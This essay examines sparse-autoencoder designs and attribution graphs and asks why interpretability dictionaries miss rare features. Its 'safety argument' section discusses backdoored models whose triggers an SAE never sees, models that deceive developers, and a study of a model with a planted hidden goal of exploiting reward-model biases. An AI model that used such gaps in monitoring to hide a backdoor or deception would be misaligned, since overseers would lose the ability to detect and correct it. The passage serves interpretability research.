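Some features may not be tied to a subject. Memorized passages, for example, can come from any kind of text. Finding the right text is also hard for deception, because a search that starts from examples of it will mostly retrieve text about people who deceive. If a model had a feature that was active when the model itself was misleading a user, researchers would need text from the model's own conversations, and they would need to know which ones to include.

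Covering every subject this way would take most of the resources needed for one general dictionary. If each domain made up one token in 100,000, researchers would need 100,000 specialized SAEs to cover all text. With 10,000 living latents in each, the SAEs would have a billion latents in total, as many as the general dictionary researchers were trying to avoid.

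## Can a better dictionary reach rare features without choosing the data?

Olah left open whether some variant of dictionary learning could be orders of magnitude more efficient. Researchers have proposed many designs, most of which lower reconstruction error for a given L0 or amount of computation.

Very rare features barely affect average error, so a lower average error doesn't show whether a dictionary has captured them. A more direct test would train a new design and an ordinary SAE on the same activations with the same amount of computation, then repeat Templeton and colleagues' search for named concepts in each. If the new design could find features a hundred times rarer than their widest SAE could, the frequency threshold would fall from about one in 11.7 million tokens to about one in 1.2 billion.

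### Separating detection from strength

In a standard SAE, a latent's value indicates both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. The sparsity penalty is useful for the first purpose but causes shrinkage in the second. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed, computes the two separately. Latent i is active only if its gate gᵢ is positive, and an active latent has the value zᵢ:

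gᵢ = eᵢ · x + aᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ(eᵢ · x) + bᵢ)

Both lines use the same direction eᵢ, so the design adds only two numbers per latent, the scale rᵢ and the gate's own constant aᵢ. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate.

A gate that is either open or shut provides no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalize the positive part of gᵢ and add a loss term that trains these positive parts to give a good reconstruction too. This term increases the compute for each SAE training step by up to 50%, so they compared Gated SAEs with standard SAEs that had 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction.

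A Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a JumpReLU activation, which leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the false readings of 0.31 and leaves the correct reading at 1.00. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a version in which each latent has its own adjustable threshold and the loss adds a fixed penalty for every active latent. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, because keeping only the k largest latents sets L0 directly.

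None of these rules changes the order in which features get a latent. In the allocation model, the first latent for a feature of strength 1 and frequency p lowers the average loss of a standard SAE by p(1 − λ). With a fixed penalty of λ per active latent, the reduction is the same. With TopK it is p, as long as the feature is among the k strongest on the tokens where it occurs. All three reductions are proportional to frequency, so a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens is still the last to get a latent.

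### Lower error without better features

Anthropic's interpretability team compared the three kinds of SAE in 2024 and confirmed that the Gated and TopK designs had much lower error at a given L0. The team also counted the latents that fired often.

| SAE | L0 | Latents firing on more than 1% of tokens | Latents firing on more than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
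| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

At almost the same L0, the Gated SAE had about 14 times as many latents that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens as the standard one. L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies, so at a given L0, if fairly common latents fire more, the others must fire less. The counts don't cover latents that fire once in a million tokens, but they do show a shift toward common ones.

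The team also pointed out that a method could lower the error a good deal by reducing shrinkage, without changing the dictionary's directions. In a blind rating of 100 latents, the team found no discernible difference in quality between the designs.

Error can even fall while the latents match the true features less well. *SynthSAEBench* tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the best one for what remains. These SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs tested, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but recovered the features less well. The researchers infer that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

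Reviving dead latents helps more directly, because the frequency threshold depends on the number of living latents. But the possible gain is small. The widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had 33.6 million latents, of which 11.7 million were alive. If all of them had been alive, the dictionary would have reached concepts about 2.9 times rarer, assuming the 1/N pattern held.

A latent that rarely fires isn't necessarily tracking a rare feature. At low L0, some SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* had latents that counted as dead but still fired occasionally. The rarest feature in that benchmark occurs about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that fires far less often than this can't be tracking any one feature reliably.

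### Selection across a batch

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, k, even though some tokens carry more information than others. BatchTopK instead keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so that the average number of active latents per token is k.

Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens. On the first token, three latents have values of 9, 7 and 6. On the second, two latents have values of 3 and 1. TopK keeps 9 and 7 on the first token and 3 and 1 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 9, 7, 6 and 3, so it keeps the 6 that TopK drops and drops the 1 that TopK keeps. Either of those two latents could track a rare feature, so switching to BatchTopK can lose a rare feature as well as recover one.

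BatchTopK therefore helps rare features only if they are strong, and even then only up to a limit. A latent learns from the tokens on which the SAE selects it, so if TopK already selects a rare latent on half of the tokens where its feature occurs, better selection can at most double its training examples.

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) regard the success of rare, strong latents as a fault, an "activation lottery" that crowds out weaker but more consistently active latents. Their Sampled-SAE first scores every latent over the whole batch, then chooses which latents fire from a pool of the highest-scoring ones. If k is 50 and the pool size is 5k, only 250 latents can fire anywhere in the batch.

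One of Oozeer and colleagues' scores is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared values. A latent with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens scores about 32, so a latent that fires on one token needs a strength of about 32 to match it. But the score puts occasional latents at less of a disadvantage than they describe. By their formula, a latent with strength 100 on 5% of tokens scores about three times as high as one with strength 10 on half of them, although they give this as an example of the more frequent latent ranking higher.

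On Pythia-160M, small pools gave latents that detected common test concepts better and showed less absorption, but reconstruction error was higher. Oozeer and colleagues also built artificial data to compare the recovery of common and less common features, but postponed the comparison because their SAEs reconstructed the data much worse than BatchTopK did. Even the less common features in this data were active on 2% of samples. The argument that BatchTopK favors rare latents is plausible, but these experiments don't measure whether it resolves rarer features.

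### Nested dictionaries

A nested, or Matryoshka, SAE trains several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. *SynthSAEBench* used four, made up of the first 128, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents. Each dictionary had to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss is the sum of the four errors. This counteracts absorption because the smallest dictionary has no later latents to cover a general latent's special cases, so the general latent has to fire on them too.

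The nested SAEs matched the true features better than any other design in the benchmark, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their best average F1 was about 0.88. Supervised linear probes on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that even the best SAEs did not capture.

Nesting does little to help rare features gain a latent. The first 128 latents affect all four errors, but the last 2,048 affect only the error of the full dictionary. A latent for a rare feature at the end of the list therefore reduces the total error no more than it would in an ordinary SAE, while a latent for a common feature can reduce up to four of the errors.

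The benchmark also can't test very rare features. Its SAEs trained on 200 million samples, in which a feature with a frequency of 5 in 10,000 occurs about 100,000 times. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that SAEs of five designs, including nested and JumpReLU ones, all learn roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 features. If so, the designs differ in how well they represent common features and hardly at all in how rare a feature they can learn. The study doesn't test this assumption.

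### Mixtures of small SAEs

Another way to gain efficiency is to avoid computing most latents. In a TopK SAE, the decoder can skip latents that are zero, but the encoder has to compute every latent to find the largest. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) divides the dictionary among many small SAEs, called experts. For each activation, a small network called the router assigns a probability to every expert, and only the most probable expert runs. Multiplying that expert's output by its probability lets training adjust the router.

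Left alone, a router might send everything to a few experts. Mudide and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss:

E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E)

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The term is 1 when the experts share the tokens equally and approaches E when one expert receives them all.

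The table shows the saving in computation for a dictionary of 100 million latents, divided among 100 experts of a million each. It assumes activations of 4,096 numbers, as in Mistral-7B, and 100 active latents. Running the language model takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token.

| | Dense SAE | 100 experts, one active |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the router | None | 0.4 million |
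| Multiplications in the encoder | 410 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Multiplications in the decoder | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Multiplications in the language model | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Total per token | 417 billion | 11 billion |
| Tokens needed for 1,000 examples of a feature that occurs once in 100 million | 100 billion | 100 billion |

Routing cuts the compute needed to run the SAE by a factor of about 100, but cuts the compute for the whole process by a factor of only about 38, because the language model still has to process every token. The number of tokens stays the same. The SAE also has as many parameters as before, so it takes as much storage.

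In the best case, the router sends every occurrence of the rare feature to the same expert. That expert receives a billion of the 100 billion tokens, and the feature occurs in it once per million tokens. By the 1/N pattern, an expert with a million latents would be just large enough to resolve the feature. A dense SAE with 100 million latents has the same limit. In the worst case, the router spreads the 1,000 occurrences evenly, and each expert receives only ten.

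Routing could still slow the growth in computation. Under the simple N² estimate, finding a hundred times as many features takes 10,000 times as much computation. If the number of experts also grew a hundredfold, the computation per token would stay about the same, and the total would grow only with the number of tokens, by a factor of 100. This would depend on finding enough text and on the experts not duplicating each other's work.

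Mudide and colleagues tested mixtures on GPT-2 small, with about 820 million tokens for each SAE. When they gave each expert as many latents as a whole TopK SAE, mixtures with two, four or eight experts had lower error than the TopK SAE for roughly the same computation. Mixtures could often match a TopK SAE's error using about a tenth of its computation. But when they divided a fixed total number of latents among 16 to 128 experts, the mixtures did worse than the TopK SAE.

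They attribute the loss to duplicate latents. Two features that sometimes occur together can be active at once only if the same expert has a latent for each, so useful latents have to appear in several experts. Between 5% and 10% of the latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent, compared with almost none in the TopK SAE.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, run several experts on each token and keep the largest latents across all of them. Their design, Scale SAE, also splits each expert's encoder vectors into their average and their deviations from it. Training can enlarge the deviations, which makes the latents within an expert less alike. With 24,576 latents in total and two, four or eight experts active, Scale SAE had 37% to 43% lower error than the next best design at L0 values from 32 to 128. Redundancy between latents was 99% lower than in earlier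 mixtures.

In these experiments, the single-expert Switch SAE did no better than a TopK SAE that used the same amount of computation, contrary to Mudide and colleagues' result. The size of the experts may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE experts had 768 latents each, as many as the whole TopK SAE, while Mudide and colleagues' experts had 24,576.

Both studies measured average error, the effect on the model's predictions and how interpretable the latents are. They provide good evidence that routing can save computation on a small model, but they don't establish that the extra latents represent rarer features. At these widths, the extra latents could still represent fairly common ones.

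### Narrow latents under a general parent

An expert in a mixture need not correspond to any subject, so the routing has no particular meaning. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE whose router is itself a dictionary. The SAE first computes a set of general latents and keeps the 32 largest. Each general latent is the parent of a small dictionary of narrow latents, which runs only if the parent fires. At most one narrow latent per parent can be active. For example, the SAE can represent a corgi as the direction for "dog" plus a smaller correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

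The corrections for one parent lie in a space of four or eight dimensions, so they take very little computation. With 16,384 parents and 16 narrow latents each, the SAE has about 262,000 narrow latents. On Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, computing the parents takes about 38 million multiplications per token, and the narrow latents add about 0.6 million, which is less than 2% more. A version with 64 narrow latents per parent reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation.

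This arrangement resembles Olah's example of neighborhoods and coffee shops. Suppose a dictionary had 13 million parents, some representing neighborhoods, with 100 narrow latents each. It could hold Olah's 1.3 billion features while computing little more than the 13 million parents on each token. If activations had 4,096 numbers and each parent's corrections had eight dimensions, the dictionary would have about a trillion parameters. An ordinary SAE with 1.3 billion latents would have about 11 trillion.

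The hierarchy also limits which features compete for a latent. In an ordinary SAE, training can reassign a latent for a coffee shop to any common feature that would reduce the loss more. In the hierarchy, training can only reassign it to another feature within the same parent, so an uncommon parent keeps as many narrow latents as a common one. This is the most promising design here for avoiding the preference for common features, at least in principle.

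A dictionary that groups narrow latents under parents still needs a parent for the neighborhood, and the parents compete with one another as latents do in any SAE. With 16,384 parents, the 1/N pattern would put the rarest neighborhood a parent could cover at about once in 16,000 tokens. A neighborhood that comes up once in ten million tokens is far rarer than that. If 16 narrow latents shared the activity of a parent at this limit equally, each would fire about once in 260,000 tokens.

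A narrow latent also can't fire on passages its parent misses. If the latent for the neighborhood fires on only half of the passages about a coffee shop, the narrow latents under it can't fire on the other half. Memorized passages and obscure people may not have a natural parent latent.

The hierarchy also doesn't reduce the need for examples. Muchane and colleagues trained for four passes over a billion activations from Wikipedia. Something that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear about 100 times in that data, and the later passes would repeat the same examples.

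The evidence for rarer features consists of individual cases. A parent latent for the San Francisco Bay Area had a narrower latent under it for places such as Stanford. Another parent, for ratings, had one for ratings agencies such as Nielsen, while a standard SAE with the same number of general latents had only a broader one. The hierarchical SAE had many more latents in total, so we would expect some of them to be more specific. Muchane and colleagues also found fewer separate latents for the same content in different languages, and fewer than 1% of latents failed to fire over a million tokens. Neither result measures how the coverage of features depends on their frequency.

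### How wide are recent public dictionaries?

Better designs could reach rarer features in practice if researchers used the resources they save to build much wider dictionaries. Two large public releases from 2026 instead used their resources to cover more models and more parts of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven language models. A release by He and colleagues covers three smaller models from the same family, with separate SAEs for different components of each layer in two of them. The table compares the widest SAE in each release with the widest SAEs trained on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

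| SAEs | Greatest width | Living latents at that width | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 16.8 million | About 15.6 million | 40 billion |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 33.6 million | About 11.7 million | – |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 131,072 | Nearly all | Not given with the training details |
| He and colleagues | 65,536 | Not reported | 5 or 9 billion |

*Qwen-Scope* uses TopK SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of them. This is a clear improvement on the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, where 65% of latents were dead, but that SAE was 256 times as wide. By the 1/N pattern, a dictionary with 131,072 live latents would capture concepts as rare as about one in 131,000 tokens. This is only a rough estimate, because the pattern may not hold for other models and SAE designs.

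The "millions" in He and colleagues' title must refer to the release as a whole. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and they trained SAEs at three places in each. At a width of 65,536 latents, these 84 dictionaries have about 5.5 million in total. They aren't equivalent to one dictionary of that size, because each describes a different set of activations, and many latents may represent the same features as latents at earlier layers.

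He and colleagues evaluated reconstruction, the model's predictions, and whether a latent could make the model refuse requests. They did not test coverage of concepts by frequency. They found that, for the outputs of attention layers, wider SAEs with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than SAEs with about 16,000 at the same L0, and they suggest that splitting and absorption may be responsible.

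A shortage of text probably isn't what keeps these dictionaries from reaching rarer features. A feature that occurs once in 65,536 tokens appears about 76,000 times in five billion tokens, and one that occurs once in a million tokens appears 5,000 times. The same text could probably support a much wider dictionary. A single-layer SAE with all 5.5 million of He and colleagues' latents would have been wider than the second-largest of the three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

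## How much do rare features matter for understanding a network?

Even with better designs, dictionaries will probably remain incomplete for some time. How much this matters depends on what researchers want to know. A feature may improve a model's predictions on average, or it may determine what the model does on a few inputs. It may also lead to harm if nobody knows it is there.

### Average effect, local effect and harm

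A feature's average effect is how much removing it would raise the model's prediction loss, averaged over a large sample of text. Its local effect is the rise averaged over only the tokens where the feature is active. The average effect is therefore the local effect multiplied by the fraction of tokens where the feature is active.

Suppose a model has a feature for one coffee shop, active on one token in 100 million, and uses it to name the shop's owner. The model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 with the feature and 0.001 without it. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so removing the feature raises the loss from 0.11 to 6.91. The table compares this feature with one for text formatting, which is common but makes little difference on any one token.

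| | Formatting feature | Coffee shop feature |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One in 100 | One in 100 million |
| Local effect (rise in loss where active) | 0.01 | 6.80 |
| Average effect (rise in loss over all text) | 0.0001 | 0.000000068 |

On average, the formatting feature matters about 1,500 times as much as the coffee shop feature. But without the coffee shop feature, the model would nearly always fail to name the shop's owner.

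Rare features can't all be this decisive if there are many of them. If effects add up, removing 1.3 billion features, each active on one token in a billion with a local effect of 6.8, would raise the average loss by almost 9. If a reconstruction without them raises the loss by only 0.2, their average local effect is at most about 0.15 under the same assumption. Either most rare features have little effect on the prediction of the next token, or other latents partly compensate for them, or there are far fewer than 1.3 billion. A small number of rare features could still be decisive.

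The harm a rare feature can do depends on what the model does when the feature is active. If a service processes a trillion tokens a day, a feature that is active on one token in 100 million will be active about 10,000 times a day. That could do serious harm if the feature makes the model write code with a security hole, but very little if it only helps the model recall who owns a coffee shop. A feature that is rare in ordinary text can also be active much more often in use, because someone who knows what activates it can supply that input as often as they like.

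### What is a model worth with reconstructed activations?

GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute when the widest SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* favors this measure over the loss recovered, which compares the reconstructions with a baseline where the activations are replaced with zeros. Zeros damage a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

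Small changes in loss correspond to large changes in training compute. Suppose that a model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is its training compute. If the model has a loss of 2.0, training it with a tenth of the compute would have given a loss of about 2.24. An SAE whose reconstructed activations raise the loss by the same 0.24 would therefore reduce the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the compute. If a better SAE halved the rise to 0.12, the model would match one trained with about 31% of the original compute.

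This estimate dates from 2024 and applies to one SAE at one layer. It also measures an average effect, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from rare features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that fully mapping the concepts in the most advanced language models may take billions or trillions of features. Even a dictionary that large might not close the gap, because part of the error in the GPT-4 experiments hardly shrank as the SAEs got wider.

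A newer figure comes from a more demanding test. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs in every layer at once, instead of the activation at a single layer. The MLPs, which process each token separately, were replaced with transcoders. These resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

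The team's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had ten million latents. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the researchers kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Errors in early layers also change the inputs to later ones. The 50% figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 10% figure for GPT-4, and it doesn't separate missing features from other errors.

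### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model produced a particular output. To make one, they run the model on a prompt with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, and add back the reconstruction errors so that every activation matches the original. They also fix the model's normalization factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values for this prompt. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear.

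The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible output tokens and the errors. The strength of an arrow between two latents is the first latent's value times a fixed weight. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, because the transcoder can't explain where the error came from. Ameisen and colleagues call what the error nodes represent the "dark matter" of the model's mechanisms.

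Error nodes are also hard to interpret. Researchers can interpret a latent by looking at other texts on which it fires, but an error node is a different vector on every token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model therefore behaves like the original only on the prompt for which researchers computed the errors.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on errors. They ignore the signs of the arrows and scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of a path is then the product of its arrows. If A is the matrix of scaled arrows, the total influence of every node on every other is

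B = A + A² + A³ + …

where each power of A covers paths of one length. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that goes back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct inputs that do not come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

For example, suppose an output depends on one latent, which depends on a second latent, which depends on the prompt. At each of these three steps, 20% of the input comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, and it would be lower on a longer path because errors could enter at more steps.

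The table applies the same reasoning to two kinds of transcoder, each with ten million latents. In a per-layer transcoder, each latent contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer. The last column is the completeness score raised to the power of the average path length.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length | Predicted replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 | 0.60 |
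| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.40 |

The prediction is close, though this may be partly luck, because Ameisen and colleagues give the scores and the path lengths with graphs for different prompts. The result suggests that the cross-layer design has a better replacement score mainly because its paths are shorter. The share of unexplained input at each step is almost the same. Changing the design can therefore greatly reduce the influence of errors without resolving any rarer features.

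### How often do errors block an explanation?

We can't tell from these scores what share of prompts are impossible to explain because of errors. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in all their published examples despite the error nodes, but they chose examples where the method worked.

They also describe a case where their method failed. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. In the graph, latents related to refusal were active at the start of the model's reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why those latents had become active.

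The transcoder might lack a rare feature for scrambled requests. Ameisen and colleagues attribute error nodes partly to dictionaries that are too small for every concept the model represents. Another possible explanation is that the transcoder reconstructed even common features badly because the text was very unlike its training data. To test whether a rare feature is missing, researchers could train a transcoder on many similar requests and check whether new latents account for the error nodes' influence.

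Many other graphs fail for a reason unrelated to errors. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention patterns. The method takes these patterns as given, so even a complete dictionary of MLP features would not have explained the answer.

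Researchers also prune these graphs to make them readable. In an example about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55, which lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* considered only the 7,500 most influential latents and then kept the nodes that accounted for 80% of the influence. Pruning doesn't remove features for being rare, because it depends on influence for the prompt in question. If the dictionary has a latent for an obscure coffee shop, that latent can be one of the largest nodes in a graph about the shop.

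### The safety argument

The strongest reason to care about rare features is that dangerous behavior may also be rare. For example, a model could have a backdoor, behaving normally until its input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger never occurs in an SAE's training text, the SAE has no examples from which to learn a latent for it. Widening the dictionary would not help, and researchers could oversample the trigger only if they already knew it.

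Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. They also note that ordinary safety training, and tests in which people try to provoke bad behavior, are not reliable against a model that deceives its developers. That is a reason to look for deception inside the model, but the more features the dictionary is missing, the less reassuring it is to find no sign of it.

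Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. If their method detects 90% of backdoors and never raises false alarms, finding nothing lowers their estimate to about 1%. If it detects only 20%, their estimate falls only to about 8%.

A dictionary with no latent for a backdoor's trigger might still have latents that reveal the behavior the trigger causes. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, would probably use features the model also uses for ordinary code. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security vulnerabilities, backdoors in code, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents like these might become active during the behavior. But someone checking the model before release might never see this happen, because their tests might not include the trigger.

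Templeton and colleagues also caution against reading much into the existence of such latents. A model can represent lying without being able to lie well, or be able to lie without doing so. Similarly, a latent for backdoors in code doesn't show that the model itself has a backdoor.

Researchers can test these ideas on models they have planted a behavior in. Anthropic's interpretability team examined a model with a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. To the team's surprise, latents for these biases were active in every conversation the model had with a user, even when the biases were irrelevant.

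This result is encouraging for that kind of hidden goal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rarity because the relevant features were common in conversations. Anthropic's search for latents about biological weapons doesn't either, because the team hadn't planted a behavior with a known trigger.

A better test would use a single model with a planted backdoor. Researchers could train several SAEs on this model, varying only how often the trigger appears in the SAEs' training text, from never to once in a million tokens, and check which SAEs have a latent for the trigger. Keeping the model fixed would also avoid the confound in the coverage study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

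### Does understanding a network require a complete dictionary?

Barez and colleagues distinguish a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability, which concentrates on particular safety tasks, from an "ambitious" one, which aims for a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar long-term goal for research on circuits, in which every unit and connection is understandable and the description holds for all inputs. Both ambitious goals require accounting for the network's rare features.

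For other purposes, it may be enough to understand the general mechanisms that rare features take part in. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, latents for people and things the model knows about suppress latents that represent being unable to answer a question. Researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. If the same mechanism applies to little-known coffee shops, researchers can understand it without finding a latent for each shop.

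Explaining one particular answer can require a rare feature. Suppose a model answers a question about a little-known shop because a feature for that shop suppressed the "can't answer" latents. If the dictionary lacks the shop feature, its effect is part of the reconstruction error. Attribution graphs also show only active latents by default, so the graph could omit both the shop feature and the latents it suppressed.

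Larger dictionaries can also make general mechanisms harder to see. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and latents became less general as the transcoder grew. To recover the general mechanism, researchers group related latents by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

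Some of this work can be automated. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster latents into labeled groups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the language model GPT-5 mini groups and labels the latents. The researchers tested this on 15 existing graphs and a simple task about capital cities, using a single model and set of transcoders. A dictionary with a billion latents would need this kind of automation, since no team could examine each one.

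Researchers can also mislabel latents they have already found. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check every latent against all the sums in the range they studied, and they found that they had mislabeled some. One latent responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, but they had thought it represented a sum that ends in 5. Mistakes like this are probably more common for vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal. For many explanations, more accurate labels may help more than additional latents.

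Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, which doesn't require a complete dictionary. For example, if headlines expressing surprise attract more clicks, that remains true even if the SAE has missed many other concepts.

However, Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if researchers could not have named it as the answer to their question, so an unknown concept need not be rare. Surprise, for example, is a familiar concept, but its connection with clicks was unknown. Discoveries like this one are therefore not evidence that SAEs find rare features.

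Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for auditing models, for example to find concepts that bias their outputs. An audit that uses an incomplete dictionary can find problems, but it can't rule out others.

### Neurons instead of latents

Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by using the network's own neurons as the units of explanation. They adopted dictionary learning because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons can still give compact explanations.

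They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", which takes "are" rather than "is". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the units with the highest estimates, set the others to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained.

Earlier studies had compared SAEs with the numbers in an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the values of the neurons inside the MLP, before the last matrix combines them, which made the explanations about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, making the explanation about as compact as one based on SAE latents. They also found small groups of neurons for each step in questions where the model must work out a city's state and then that state's capital.

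Ameisen and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about neurons. When they set every neuron below a threshold to zero, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on all their measures. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues selected neurons for a specific task, while Ameisen and colleagues applied the same threshold to all kinds of text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* begins to compare the two kinds of units directly on the task about capitals.

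Using neurons does not make rare features easier to understand. Suppose a neuron responds to French verbs, legal citations and one coffee shop. Researchers label neurons by looking at text that activates them, and a sample of ten million tokens would probably contain plenty of verbs and citations but no mention of the shop. On a prompt about the shop, the neuron would then appear in the explanation with a label about verbs and citations. An error node at least shows that something is unexplained. Verb agreement is also very common, so experiments on it don't test how well neurons explain rare knowledge.

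### Looking in the weights

The network's weights are a more promising place to look for rare features, because they contain whatever the model has learned, even if no available text activates it. For the same reason, they suit the indirect study of memorization features that Olah had in mind.

One approach uses a transcoder's global weights, the prompt-independent connections between its latents. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for producing a number that ends in 5 receive input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". In principle, researchers could use such connections to find what can activate a dangerous behavior without first finding a prompt that does.

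But this works only for latents already in the dictionary. Many of the connections are also interference between latents that are never active together. Researchers could remove these by keeping only connections between latents that are sometimes active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this would discard important connections in which one latent suppresses another. It could also discard genuine connections from very rare latents, which might never be active in the sample.

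A simplified memory shows why weights might reveal memorized passages that activations do not. Suppose a layer stores each passage as a pair of vectors, a key k that represents the opening words and a value v that represents the continuation. Its weight matrix is the sum

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each term turns its own key into the corresponding value. If all the vectors have length 1 and the keys are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by k₁ gives exactly v₁. Every passage then contributes equally to the sum of the squared entries of W, whether it occurs once in a thousand tokens or once in a billion. In the activations, its contribution is proportional to its frequency. Real training may store rare passages more weakly, but the gap between rare and common passages could still be much smaller in W than in the activations.

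It is harder to recover the separate passages from W. Let k₊ be (k₁ + k₂)/√2 and k₋ be (k₁ − k₂)/√2, and define v₊ and v₋ in the same way. Then

v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = v₊k₊ᵀ + v₋k₋ᵀ

The two sides are the same matrix, so researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether the layer stored the two original passages or two mixtures of them. They could tell using text in which the passages occur separately, but they lack such text for very rare passages.

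Ameisen and colleagues mention methods that break a network's parameters into simpler components, using estimates of how much each component affects the output. These methods have had some early success on small networks. If the estimates come from a sample of ordinary text, a component the network uses only for one rare passage will seem to have no effect.
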